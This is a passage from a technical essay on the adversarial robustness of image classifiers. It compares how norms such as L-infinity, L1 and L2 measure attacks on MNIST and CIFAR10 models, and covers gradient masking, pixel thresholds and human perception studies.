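| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Madry model | 98.8% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 0.19 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Analysis by synthesis (ABS) | 99.0% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

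The re-test confirms that the defence works in L-infinity, the norm its designers chose. Fooling the Madry model takes an L-infinity change more than four times as large as fooling the undefended network does. The difference is small in L2, and in L0 the Madry model is the weakest of the six models. Changing four pixels is typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the undefended network. When the attacker could change up to 12 pixels, the Madry model classified no images correctly, while the undefended network classified 19% correctly.

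This weakness appears even when the changed pixels are chosen at random. Such noise fooled the Madry model after a median of 13.5 changed pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network.

Some of the Madry model's robustness carried over to L2, although far less than PGD had suggested. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the Madry model kept 35% accuracy and the undefended network 8%. Schott and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that L2 adversarial changes are as small for the Madry model as for undefended networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, kept 53% at the same limit without any adversarial training.

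The inequalities limit the L2 distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example to between 1 and 28 times the L-infinity distance. For the Madry model, whose median L-infinity distance is 0.34, the median L2 distance could have been anything from 0.34 to about 9.5. It was 1.4, near the bottom of that range. The undefended network's median of 1.1 is about halfway up its range of 0.08 to about 2.2.

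In the re-test, Schott's group could query the model without limit and found adversarial examples about a third as large in L2 as those Sharma and Chen made with EAD at $\kappa = 30$. Sharma and Chen's transfer attack therefore changed the images much more than was needed to fool the model.

### Why thresholds stop small changes

The thresholds in the Madry model's first layer work unusually well on MNIST because its pixels are nearly binary. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) reports that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

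Suppose a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a cut-off at 0.5, before passing the image to an ordinary network. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, but it still rounds to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cut-off, which leaves the attacker about 47 of the 784 pixels to work with.

Most successful L0 attacks need fewer than 47 pixels, so the argument does not prove that a network with rounded pixels is robust. But the attacker cannot choose which 47 pixels are available. Grey pixels mostly lie along the edges of strokes, where changing them makes the digit slightly thicker or thinner.

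Estimates of how well rounding works without adversarial training vary. Tramèr and colleagues measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 0.3, close to the Madry model's error rate. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding raised robust accuracy from 0% to 74.64%. In Schott's tests, the network with rounded pixels kept 64% accuracy at 0.3, compared with 88% for the Madry model, although both had a median distance of 0.34. Differences in attack strength probably explain part of the variation. In Schott's tests, the network with rounded pixels kept 70% accuracy under a single iterative attack, and 64% when an image was counted as lost if any attack succeeded.

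At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, adversarial training achieved more than rounding alone. But rounding, which takes one line of code and relies on a peculiarity of the dataset, can provide much of the Madry model's L-infinity robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) similarly reports that networks with built-in thresholds needed significantly fewer training images to become robust in L-infinity.

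Thresholds do not protect against large changes and can amplify them. An attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for it to round to white. Flipping $k$ black pixels to white therefore takes an L2 distortion of only $0.5\sqrt{k}$, instead of the $\sqrt{k}$ needed without rounding. Schott's results fit this calculation. Adding rounding to the undefended network raised its median L-infinity distance from 0.08 to 0.34 and lowered its median L2 distance from 1.1 to 0.9. Adding it to ABS, a model that Schott's group designed, raised the L-infinity distance from 0.23 to 0.44 and lowered the L2 distance from 2.3 to 1.3. These are the clearest available comparisons of a threshold's effect, because the rest of the model is nearly the same in each pair.

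The Madry model learned a softer kind of threshold. The strongest of its three working filters computes approximately

$$\max(0,\ 1.34\,(x - 0.3))$$

for a pixel of value $x$. A black pixel raised to 1 produces an output of 0.94, the same as real ink. The filter also gives each pixel's value separately, whereas an ordinary filter blends a pixel with its neighbours and so may dilute a single speck. This could explain why the Madry model is weaker than the undefended network in L0, but Schott's group did not test it.

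Unlike rounding, this filter still responds when an attacker slightly darkens a white pixel. Lowering the pixel from 1 to 0.7 reduces the output from 0.94 to 0.54. That may be one reason why Mądry and colleagues gained no robustness when they built such thresholds into a network by hand without adversarial training, while rounding, which removes small changes to both black and white pixels, works fairly well by itself.

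### How thresholds hide adversarial examples

The same thresholds explain why PGD overestimated the model's L2 robustness. The filter above outputs zero for a black pixel and still outputs zero if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, so its gradient is also zero. Raising the pixel to 1 might change the model's answer, but the gradient at the starting point doesn't show this, so an attacker following gradients has almost no information about which few pixels to flip.

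In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain why gradient masking can affect L1 and L2 attacks on the MNIST challenge model without affecting the contest's L-infinity attacks. They find that the loss resembles a staircase, with flat stretches and sudden steps. For most pixels, an L-infinity attack limited to 0.3 stays on one flat stretch, where the loss is smooth enough for PGD to work well. An earlier explanation, that adversarial training makes gradients smaller, does not account for the difference between norms.

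*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* lists several warning signs of gradient masking, and Schott's L2 results for the Madry model show at least three of that 2021 paper's signs:

| Expected if gradients are useful | L2 result for the Madry model |
|---|---|
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones | Median of 4.8 for iterative gradient attack, 1.4 for Boundary Attack |
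| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | Median of 4.8 for iterative gradient attack, 3.7 for transfer attacks |
| An attack without a limit always succeeds | Single-step gradient attack failed on at least half of the images |

None of this happened with the undefended network, where the median perturbation was 1.1 for the iterative gradient attack and 1.2 for the Boundary Attack. In L-infinity, the best white-box gradient attack on the Madry model reached 0.34, which is smaller than the transfer attacks' 0.39, as expected.

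At an L2 limit of 1.5, the Madry model's accuracy was 88% under the iterative gradient attack alone but 35% under all the attacks together. Tramèr and Boneh found a larger gap on their own copy of the model at a limit of 2, where accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack.

Gradient masking also helps explain why EAD succeeded against the Madry model. Sharma and Chen's source networks do not have these thresholds, so their gradients were still useful. Running EAD or Carlini–Wagner directly on the Madry model would give the attacker more knowledge but less useful gradients, so white-box access is not necessarily an advantage. A simple search using labels worked better against this model than the standard gradient methods.

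However, the number of thresholds in a model does not show how badly it masks gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* examined several defended MNIST networks and found that those with sparse filters were often vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. But it found no consistent relationship between the number of these filters and the presence of gradient masking, and a model with more of them could do better against decision-based attacks, so the later layers must matter as well.

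### Larger shifts and rotated digits

Eykholt and colleagues measured the sharp drop in accuracy just outside the training limit. At a budget of 0.35, a network trained with Mądry's method kept only 34.88% accuracy, while one that combined adversarial training with rounding kept 87.13%. Schott and colleagues point out that the Mądry model beats ABS with rounded pixels by 88% to 77% at 0.3 but would clearly lose at 0.35. The ranking of these two defences therefore depends on the exact limit the contest set.

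Galloway and colleagues tried an attack that needs no gradients or search. They added or subtracted the same constant at every pixel and clipped the result to the permitted range. To a person, this looks mostly like a change in the background's shade. The Madry model behaved reasonably well within its stated limit of 0.3, but beyond that it did worse than an undefended network. The thresholds may explain this, since a shift of 0.4 takes every black background pixel past 0.3 at once and activates filters that are normally inactive over most of the image.

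Tramèr and colleagues instead rotated each digit by 20 degrees before attacking it, and kept the L-infinity budget at 0.3. Rotation alone left the error rate below 5%. When they followed it with an iterative gradient attack, the accuracy of both the Madry model and their own network with rounded pixels fell to 65%. After they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50% for both.

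These changes weakened the models considerably but did not defeat them completely. Combining rotation with the gradient attack did more damage than the two did separately. For the network with rounded pixels, their separate error rates add up to at most about 16%, but together they caused an error rate of 35%. One possible reason is that rotating an image on a pixel grid can blur the edges of strokes, creating more grey pixels that a change of 0.3 can push across a threshold. The rotated digits may also be closer to the point where the network changes its answer. Tramèr's group did not separate these effects.

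The test is useful because it keeps the L-infinity attack at exactly the permitted size and changes only the starting image, to a slightly rotated copy that people can read just as easily. Robustness measured around the upright test images therefore doesn't carry over to the rotated copies, even under the same L-infinity limit.

### A model built around L2

The ABS model in the table shows that robustness can also fail to carry over in the other direction. ABS stands for "analysis by synthesis". Schott and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, the program searches each generator for the input that best reproduces the image, then picks the digit whose generator does best. Leaving out constants, the score for class $c$ is

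$$\max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \text{penalty for an unusual } z \right]$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the picture that the generator for digit $c$ makes from the input $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how strictly the model judges differences.

If an attacker changes an image by $\varepsilon$ in L2, the image's distance from any generated picture changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The score therefore changes gradually, without the jumps that a threshold creates. Schott's group used this to estimate a lower bound on the L2 change needed to fool ABS. The estimated bound averages 0.69 over the test images. It depends on the search finding the best input for each generator, which the group checked by brute-force sampling but did not prove.

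An L2 guarantee of 0.69 implies an L-infinity guarantee of $0.69/28$, or about 0.025. ABS's measured L-infinity robustness was better than that, but still poor. Its accuracy was 80% at an L2 limit of 1.5 but only 8% at an L-infinity limit of 0.3. This is not surprising, since changing every pixel by 0.3 produces an L2 distortion of 8.4, nearly four times the median L2 distance at which ABS fails. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes that ABS is stronger than adversarial training in L0 and L2 but very weak in L-infinity.

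ABS may be less robust than these figures suggest. Its design prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, and Schott's group acknowledges that this could give ABS an unfair advantage. The group wrote a special attack that uses the model's own generators, but says it cannot rule out stronger attacks. ABS is also not yet an alternative for harder images, since it classified only 54% of unaltered colour photographs from CIFAR10 correctly in a preliminary test.

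### Colour images

Rounding pixels to black or white helps little with colour photographs, because much of their content is in intermediate values. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple way to remove adversarial changes from ImageNet photographs. If the Madry model's weakness to L0 and L2 attacks came entirely from its thresholds, we might expect L-infinity robustness to carry over to other norms better on colour images.

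The measurements that Tramèr and Boneh made on CIFAR10 in 2019 give only limited support to this idea. They trained one network against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and another against L1 changes of up to 2000/255, or about 7.8. An attacker with that L1 budget could change seven of an image's 3,072 colour values by their full range. The figures are each network's accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks:

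| Network | Unaltered images | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Trained against L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

L-infinity training gave some protection against L1 attacks, but far less than training against L1 directly. Robustness from L1 training carried over much better to L-infinity attacks. This result depends on the perturbation budget chosen for each norm, so it does not show that L1 is generally the better norm to train with.

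The gradient masking seen on MNIST does not appear here. For the network trained against L-infinity, the gradient-based EAD attack reduced accuracy to 17.6%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack reduced it only to 52.7%. So the large error in the original L2 evaluation may well be specific to MNIST, but L-infinity robustness does not fully protect against other norms here either. Tramèr and Boneh also cite Daniel Kang and colleagues, who found that ImageNet models trained against one type of change were not robust to others. Robustness in newer defences could carry over better or worse than in these 2019 networks, and an L-infinity score alone would not be enough to tell which.

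## Whether the largest pixel change tracks what people see

An L-infinity defence protects only partly against attacks in other norms, so the choice of norm needs a justification. Mądry and colleagues justified theirs by perceptual similarity. This justification combines two claims, either of which could be false while the other is true. The first is that a small L-infinity distance is necessary for two images to look alike, so any image outside the limit looks different from the original. The second is that a small distance is sufficient, so every image inside the limit looks like the original.

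Sharma and Chen dispute that two images must have a small L-infinity distance to look alike to people. If images with a small distance can also look different, the test can count a model's correct answer as an error.

"Look alike" can mean that a viewer cannot tell two images apart, or only that the viewer reads the same digit in both. The contest's limit of 0.3 clearly fails the first, stricter standard. Sharma and Chen found visible noise in PGD images at 0.3, even though those images rarely fooled the Madry model. The limit is easier to defend if the viewer only has to read the same digit in both.

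### A pen stroke moved by one pixel

Suppose a vertical pen stroke is 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, with ink of value 1 on a background of 0. Moving it one pixel to the right erases 20 pixels along its left edge and fills 20 along its right edge. Nobody would read a different digit, but the L-infinity distortion is 1, the highest possible value.

When an image moves one pixel to the right, each pixel takes the value of its left neighbour. The distortion is therefore the largest difference between two neighbouring pixels in the same row:

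$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |x_{i-1} - x_i|$$

Shifting a stroke with softer edges by one pixel, where one pixel of value 0.5 separates ink from background, still gives a distortion of 0.5. To stay within the contest's limit of 0.3, every edge would have to fade through at least three intermediate greys. Strokes in MNIST are only a few pixels wide and mostly solid, so few digits could move sideways within that limit.

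L1 and L2 are also poor measures of this shift. Moving the stroke produces an L1 distortion of 40 and an L2 distortion of 6.3, about twice the distances between the 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits (19.9 in L1 and 3.21 in L2). The example shows that two images can show the same digit even when the L-infinity distance between them is large, but it gives no reason to prefer L1 or L2.

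### What people notice in photographs

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) pointed out that the apparent size of a change depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change to any one pixel. The paper used the L2 norm but treated the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

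*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested the assumption on people. According to Sen and colleagues, the study showed that people may put two altered versions of a small image into different categories even if both are equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L-infinity. They saw three weaknesses in the design: it covered only those three norms, it required a limit fixed in advance, and it asked people to categorise images, although viewers notice a change long before it affects how they categorise the image.

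Sen's group instead measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can detect. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel from 0 to 255. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the photograph first looked different from the original.

The group changed each photograph in ten different ways. Eight of these moved a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, for example in a central patch, in scattered dots or around the animal's eyes. The other two followed patterns from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The group recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

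Participants noticed different kinds of change to the same photograph at different L-infinity distortions, so L-infinity does not track what people notice. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed changes to a 101-by-101-pixel patch at a distortion of 12, but noticed changes to an 8-by-12-pixel patch only at 35. A limit of 20 would therefore allow some changes to the large patch that most people could see, while forbidding some changes to the small patch that most people could not see. A small L-infinity distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike in the strict sense that people notice no difference.

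L1 distortion was a worse guide to what participants noticed. On the panda photograph, they noticed the fast gradient sign pattern at a median L1 distortion of 1,068,581, which corresponds to moving nearly every colour value in the image by about 4. They noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at 8,928, which corresponds to moving 288 colour values by 31 each.

The medians also allow a comparison between norms. If a norm matched perception, it would give the same size to two changes that people only just noticed, so the ratio between the two sizes would be 1:

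| Norm | Panda: whole image and 96 scattered pixels | Cat: large patch and small patch |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 120 | 36 |
| L2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm ($p = 3$) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 7.8 | 2.9 |

The concentrated change is larger under L-infinity, while the widespread one is larger under the other three norms. Relative to what these participants noticed, L-infinity exaggerates concentrated changes, as Sharma and Chen argued, but L1 understates them by far more. An attack that minimises L1 will therefore tend to produce changes that people notice sooner than their L1 size suggests.

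Sen's group found that the 3-norm fitted their data better than the other measures they tried, including a standard index of structural similarity and distances inside a neural network. EAD's average distortions at $\kappa = 30$ imply a 3-norm of roughly 2.1 to 2.6. Shifting every pixel by 0.3, which the contest allowed, gives 2.8. This supports Sharma and Chen's judgement that the contest excluded some changes no more visible than those it permitted. The support is weak because the 3-norm fits barely visible changes to three colour photographs and may not suit obvious changes to black-and-white digits.

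One of the group's tests shows that no $p$-norm fits perception exactly, not even the 3-norm. Participants saw two changes to the cat, each altering 288 red values by equal amounts. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 when the altered values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. A $p$-norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so both changes have the same size at the same strength.

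Many participants never noticed a change to the red value of a single pixel, even at the maximum strength of 128, half the full range. An L-infinity distortion of 0.5 can thus be invisible in a photograph. It would probably be easier to see on the plain black background of an MNIST digit. Participants could compare the altered image with the original, so someone who sees only the altered image may miss larger changes.

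### Different attacks with the same budget

Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can also differ in how visibly they alter an image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 40 altered photographs, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and 30% and 32% from two versions of M-Attack.

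Participants had to pick 20 of the 40 images, so the four rates must average 50% and can only rank the attacks, not show how often people detect them. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues mixed images from the newer version of M-Attack with unaltered ones. At a budget of 16/255, people identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly marked 2% of the unaltered ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly marked 7%. The samples are small and the researchers were testing their own attack, but the gap between 84% and about 30% is large and suggests that the budget alone is a poor guide to how visible an attack will be.

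This is partly because a norm limits the size of a change without fixing its shape. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured the shape for norms with $p$ between 1 and 2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang attacked nine kinds of network on four sets of colour images. To compare attacks of equal strength, they chose each budget so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level.

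They then measured how concentrated each change was in a few pixels and how smoothly it varied between neighbouring pixels. Earlier work links both properties to changes that are harder to see. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best combination of the two, although the best value depended on the network and the images.

Concentration peaked near $p = 1.3$, not at $p = 1$ as the usual account of L1 would predict. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm. Their algorithm for $p = 1$ generally altered more pixels than the one they used for $p = 1.01$, although the two norms are almost identical. How an attack looks therefore depends on the search method as well as the norm, which may also be true of EAD. Duhme and colleagues did not test L-infinity or ask people to judge the images, so their results do not show that values near 1.4 are best for human viewers.

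### Small changes that alter the digit

The evidence so far does not show whether people still read the same digit when pixels change by up to 0.3. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for cases in which they do not.

Their simplest example uses a network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker could take a 1 and add the missing strokes of a 4 in a grey of 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5. A person can see the new strokes, but the rounding that protects the network from small changes also removes them, so the network receives the same image as before and still outputs 1, which is now wrong.

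Jacobsen and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. The person's answer changes but the model's does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

A budget of 0.3 makes this harder. An attacker can brighten the background to 0.3 and fade the ink to 0.7, so the new strokes are less than half as bright as the old ones. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the smallest possible difference in brightness between solid old ink and new ink is

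$$(1 - \varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

which is 0.4 at a budget of 0.3, 0.2 at 0.4, and zero at 0.5. We would therefore expect people to change their answer much more often as the budget approaches 0.5. The Madry model may not respond to the new strokes at all, since the strongest filter in its first layer outputs zero for any pixel up to 0.3.

Jacobsen's group wrote a program to make these images. It rotates, shifts, stretches and resizes training images of a different digit to find one that closely matches the original. It then moves every pixel of the original towards the matching image by up to 0.3. The program doesn't use a classifier, so researchers can test any model on the same images.

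Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Everyone labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly. The paper's table lists a 21% success rate for the L-infinity attack, but its text reports that people agreed on a new digit in only 14 of 100 cases and agreed that the digit had not changed in 74. The 21% probably counts every image for which a new digit received the most votes, while the 14 counts only images for which 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit.

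A version of the attack that limited the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) succeeded more often, in 55% of cases by the table or 48% by the stricter count. It changed about 26 pixels on average. L0 therefore has the same fault as L-infinity.

Jacobsen's group then tested six models on the images that people read as a new digit. With one exception, every model gave the old label to every successful L-infinity example. The undefended network did so too, so this result does not show that robust training causes the problem. The L0 images give some support for that claim, since a network designed for L0 robustness agreed with people on 38% of them, compared with 54% for the undefended network.

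Many of the same researchers took the experiment further in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They added images that a person had adjusted by hand, and a larger budget:

| L-infinity budget | Automatic attack: people read a new digit | Hand-made attack: people read a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% is consistent with the shrinking difference in brightness between old and new ink. The paper reports that more robust models disagree with people more often, and that even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 do worse on such images than an undefended network.

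These rates change what counts as a good score in the MNIST challenge. Suppose an attacker can turn 26% of the test digits into another digit within the limit of 0.3. A model that always agreed with people would change its answer on those images. Each change would count as an error, so the model's robust accuracy could be no higher than 74%.

The strongest known attack reduces the Madry model's accuracy to 88.00%. If the 26% holds for the whole test set, part of that score probably comes from keeping labels that people would change. But the 26% comes from only 100 images and depends on how much agreement among viewers we require. If we use the 14% from the earlier study, a model that changed its labels whenever people did could score at most 86%, and the difference from 88.00% is too small to mean much.

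Networks without any defence can be insensitive to much larger changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) used gradients to make large, obvious changes that leave the model's correct answer in place. On CIFAR10, an ordinary network kept its original label with almost full confidence while the photograph turned into coloured noise. Adversarial training did not reduce this attack's success. Excessive insensitivity therefore does not require robust training, even if such training makes it worse for changes within the budget.

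Borji also compared these changes with random noise of equal L2 size. At an L2 distortion of 16, a second, separately trained network recognised about 49% of the photographs altered by the attack but only about 15% of those with random noise. This suggests that L2 distance also does not predict whether an image stays recognisable. However, the comparison used the second network in place of human viewers, and a pilot study with five people was too small to confirm the difference.

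Some evidence suggests that even the much smaller limits used for colour photographs allow changes that alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two images altered within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The changes made a defended model label a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. When Fort showed the altered images at a lecture and offered a short list of possible answers, most of the audience chose the same wrong labels as the model.

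If people do see a road, the model's new answer is reasonable and the benchmark wrongly counts it as a failure. But the test was very informal. Fort does not say how many people took part, and he showed them only two images and restricted the possible answers. He was also defending a method he had helped to design. The result is a reason to run a proper study of the 8/255 limit, but it does not show how often such images occur.

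### Why no single limit works

L-infinity is arguably the best of the simple norms. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest pair in L1, a 7 and a 9, is 0.996 apart in L-infinity, and the closest pair in L0 is 1.0 apart. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 can therefore allow a large total change to an image without turning it into any of these other digits. Goodfellow acknowledged that L0 and L1 can perform better in other examples.

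The comparison covers only digits that somebody wrote. An attacker can make images that lie between two of them, and people may see a different digit well before the image reaches the second. Jacobsen's attack relies on this.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs* generalizes the problem. For an original image $x$ with label $y$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class. Suppose another image is further than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ from $x$, but people still see class $y$ in it. A limit large enough to include that image also includes one that people assign to a different class. A smaller limit may exclude the image from the different class, but it also excludes the one that people still see as $y$.

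Moving an MNIST digit sideways by one pixel often puts it close to 1 away from the original in L-infinity. For about a quarter of the digits, a change of 0.3 is enough to create a different digit. No single limit can include the moved digit and exclude the new one. Choosing a separate limit for each image would not help with that quarter of the digits, because both distances are measured from the same original.

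Switching to a different distance measure will not fully solve this either. The paper proves that finding a measure without this conflict is as hard as classifying every image perfectly. Such a measure would always put two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits, so with one labelled example of each digit, copying the label of the nearest example would classify every new image correctly. The proof applies to L1, L2 and distances learned by a neural network. It rules out a perfect measure, but some measures can still be much better than others.

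Useful L-infinity budgets on MNIST must also be below 0.5, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so it can be right for only one of the ten digits. The most common digit in the test set is 1, at 11.35% of the images, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35% at a budget of 0.5 or more.

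EAD's examples had average L-infinity distortions of 0.8 or more. No classifier can do better than guessing under an L-infinity limit large enough to include a typical EAD example, so Mądry's group could not have answered Sharma and Chen's objection by raising the limit, however well they trained the model.

### Training with a larger budget

Sharma and Chen tried raising it anyway. They retrained the Madry model's architecture at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested each network against PGD at the budget used in its training:

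| Training budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 99.38% | 99.00% | 98.16% | 11.35% | 11.35% | 10.28% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.53% | 92.65% | 91.14% | 11.35% | 11.35% | 10.28% |

The budgets missing from the table all gave 11.35%. At 0.7, the network had probably learned to label every image a 7, since 10.28% of the test images are 7s.

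From 0.5 upwards, the grey square limits robust accuracy to at most 11.35%, so those results can't be used to judge the training method. Only the collapse at 0.4 needs an explanation. Sharma and Chen found it understandable because changes of that size are clearly visible, and concluded that the model could not be trained successfully above 0.3.

Later work showed that a network can be trained at 0.4. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* examines a 2019 model by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. This means that for 87% of the test images, the model answers correctly and a proof guarantees that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its answer.

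Zhang's group used a method based on interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each part of the network can take. With a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can have any value from 0 to 0.4. Multiplying that value by 2 gives a range of 0 to 0.8, and multiplying it by −1 gives a range of −0.4 to 0. For each unit in the first layer, the sum of the lowest possible contributions gives the bottom of its range, and the sum of the highest gives the top. The method repeats this calculation for the remaining layers.

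If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. Training adjusts the weights so that this holds for as many images as possible. The calculated score ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

The collapse at 0.4 was therefore a failure of that particular training run or method, not a limit on what a network can learn. The network may have been trained against the full attack before it could tell digits apart, and so learned to give the same answer for every image, which no attack could change. Programs that use interval bounds usually start with a small budget and raise it gradually, but Sharma and Chen do not describe doing this.

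The model successfully trained at 0.4 often disagreed with people about which digit an image showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tested this certified model on the paper's own label-changing images, all within the certified limit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the hand-made ones, the latter being about the rate of random guessing. People had read a new digit in 88% of the hand-made examples, so a model that never changed its answer would score about 12%. The proof was correct, but for most of the hand-made images it guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

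## Threat models with more than one norm, or none

Sharma and Chen proposed using L1 or L2 alongside L-infinity to test and train defences. Adding a second limit may give an attacker more or less freedom, depending on how the limits combine.

### Unions and intersections

In a union, the attacker may make any change that satisfies at least one of the limits. In an intersection, every change has to satisfy all of them. Suppose the limits for an MNIST digit are 0.3 in L-infinity and 10 in L1:

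| Alteration | L1 | L-infinity | In the union? | In the intersection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels changed by 1 | 10 | 1 | Yes | No |
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.3 | 235.2 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| 33 pixels changed by 0.3 | 9.9 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pen stroke moved by one pixel | 40 | 1 | No | No |

A union of norm limits suits security, because an attacker who can alter an image in either way will use whichever works. When the aim is to keep the altered image visually similar to the original, an intersection is more suitable, because people can notice a change for its size at a single pixel or for its total over all pixels. For Sen and colleagues' cat photograph, an L-infinity limit that allows a barely visible change to a small patch also allows a change to a large patch nearly three times as strong as people needed to notice it. Adding an L1 limit can exclude the change to the large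 patch and still allow the change to the small one.

Neither combination fixes every problem that a single norm has. Both exclude a moved pen stroke unless the limits are very wide. A union also contains the whole L-infinity ball, including the changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that turn some digits into others.

Researchers usually measure robustness to attacks in several norms by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in every norm. This can be much lower than the accuracy in any one norm. If L-infinity attacks fool a model on 20 images out of 100 and L1 attacks fool it on a different 20, its accuracy is 80% in each norm but its union accuracy is 60%. Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining a model that resists L-infinity attacks with one that resists L1 attacks may produce a defense that resists neither, since an attacker who fools one of the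 two models may be able to mislead the pair.

### A task where no classifier resists both norms

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for one simple artificial task, no classifier can do well against both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Each input in this task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p_0$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The weak features are noisy numbers whose average leans slightly towards the label:

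$$x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$\mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1)$ is a bell curve centred on $y\eta$ with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, then $\eta$ is 0.02, and a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all the weak features averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

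One classifier could answer with the sign of the strong feature, and another with the sign of the sum. The theorem gives the attacker a budget of $2\eta$ in L-infinity, which is 0.04 here, or 2 in L1. We can work out how each classifier does:

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack of 0.04 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

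An L-infinity attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.04 cannot flip the sign of a strong feature whose value is 1 or −1, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn it from 1 to −1. The L-infinity attacker can instead shift each of 10,000 weak features by 0.04, which lowers their sum by 400, enough to take it from its average of 200 to −200. The L1 attacker can change that sum by only 2.

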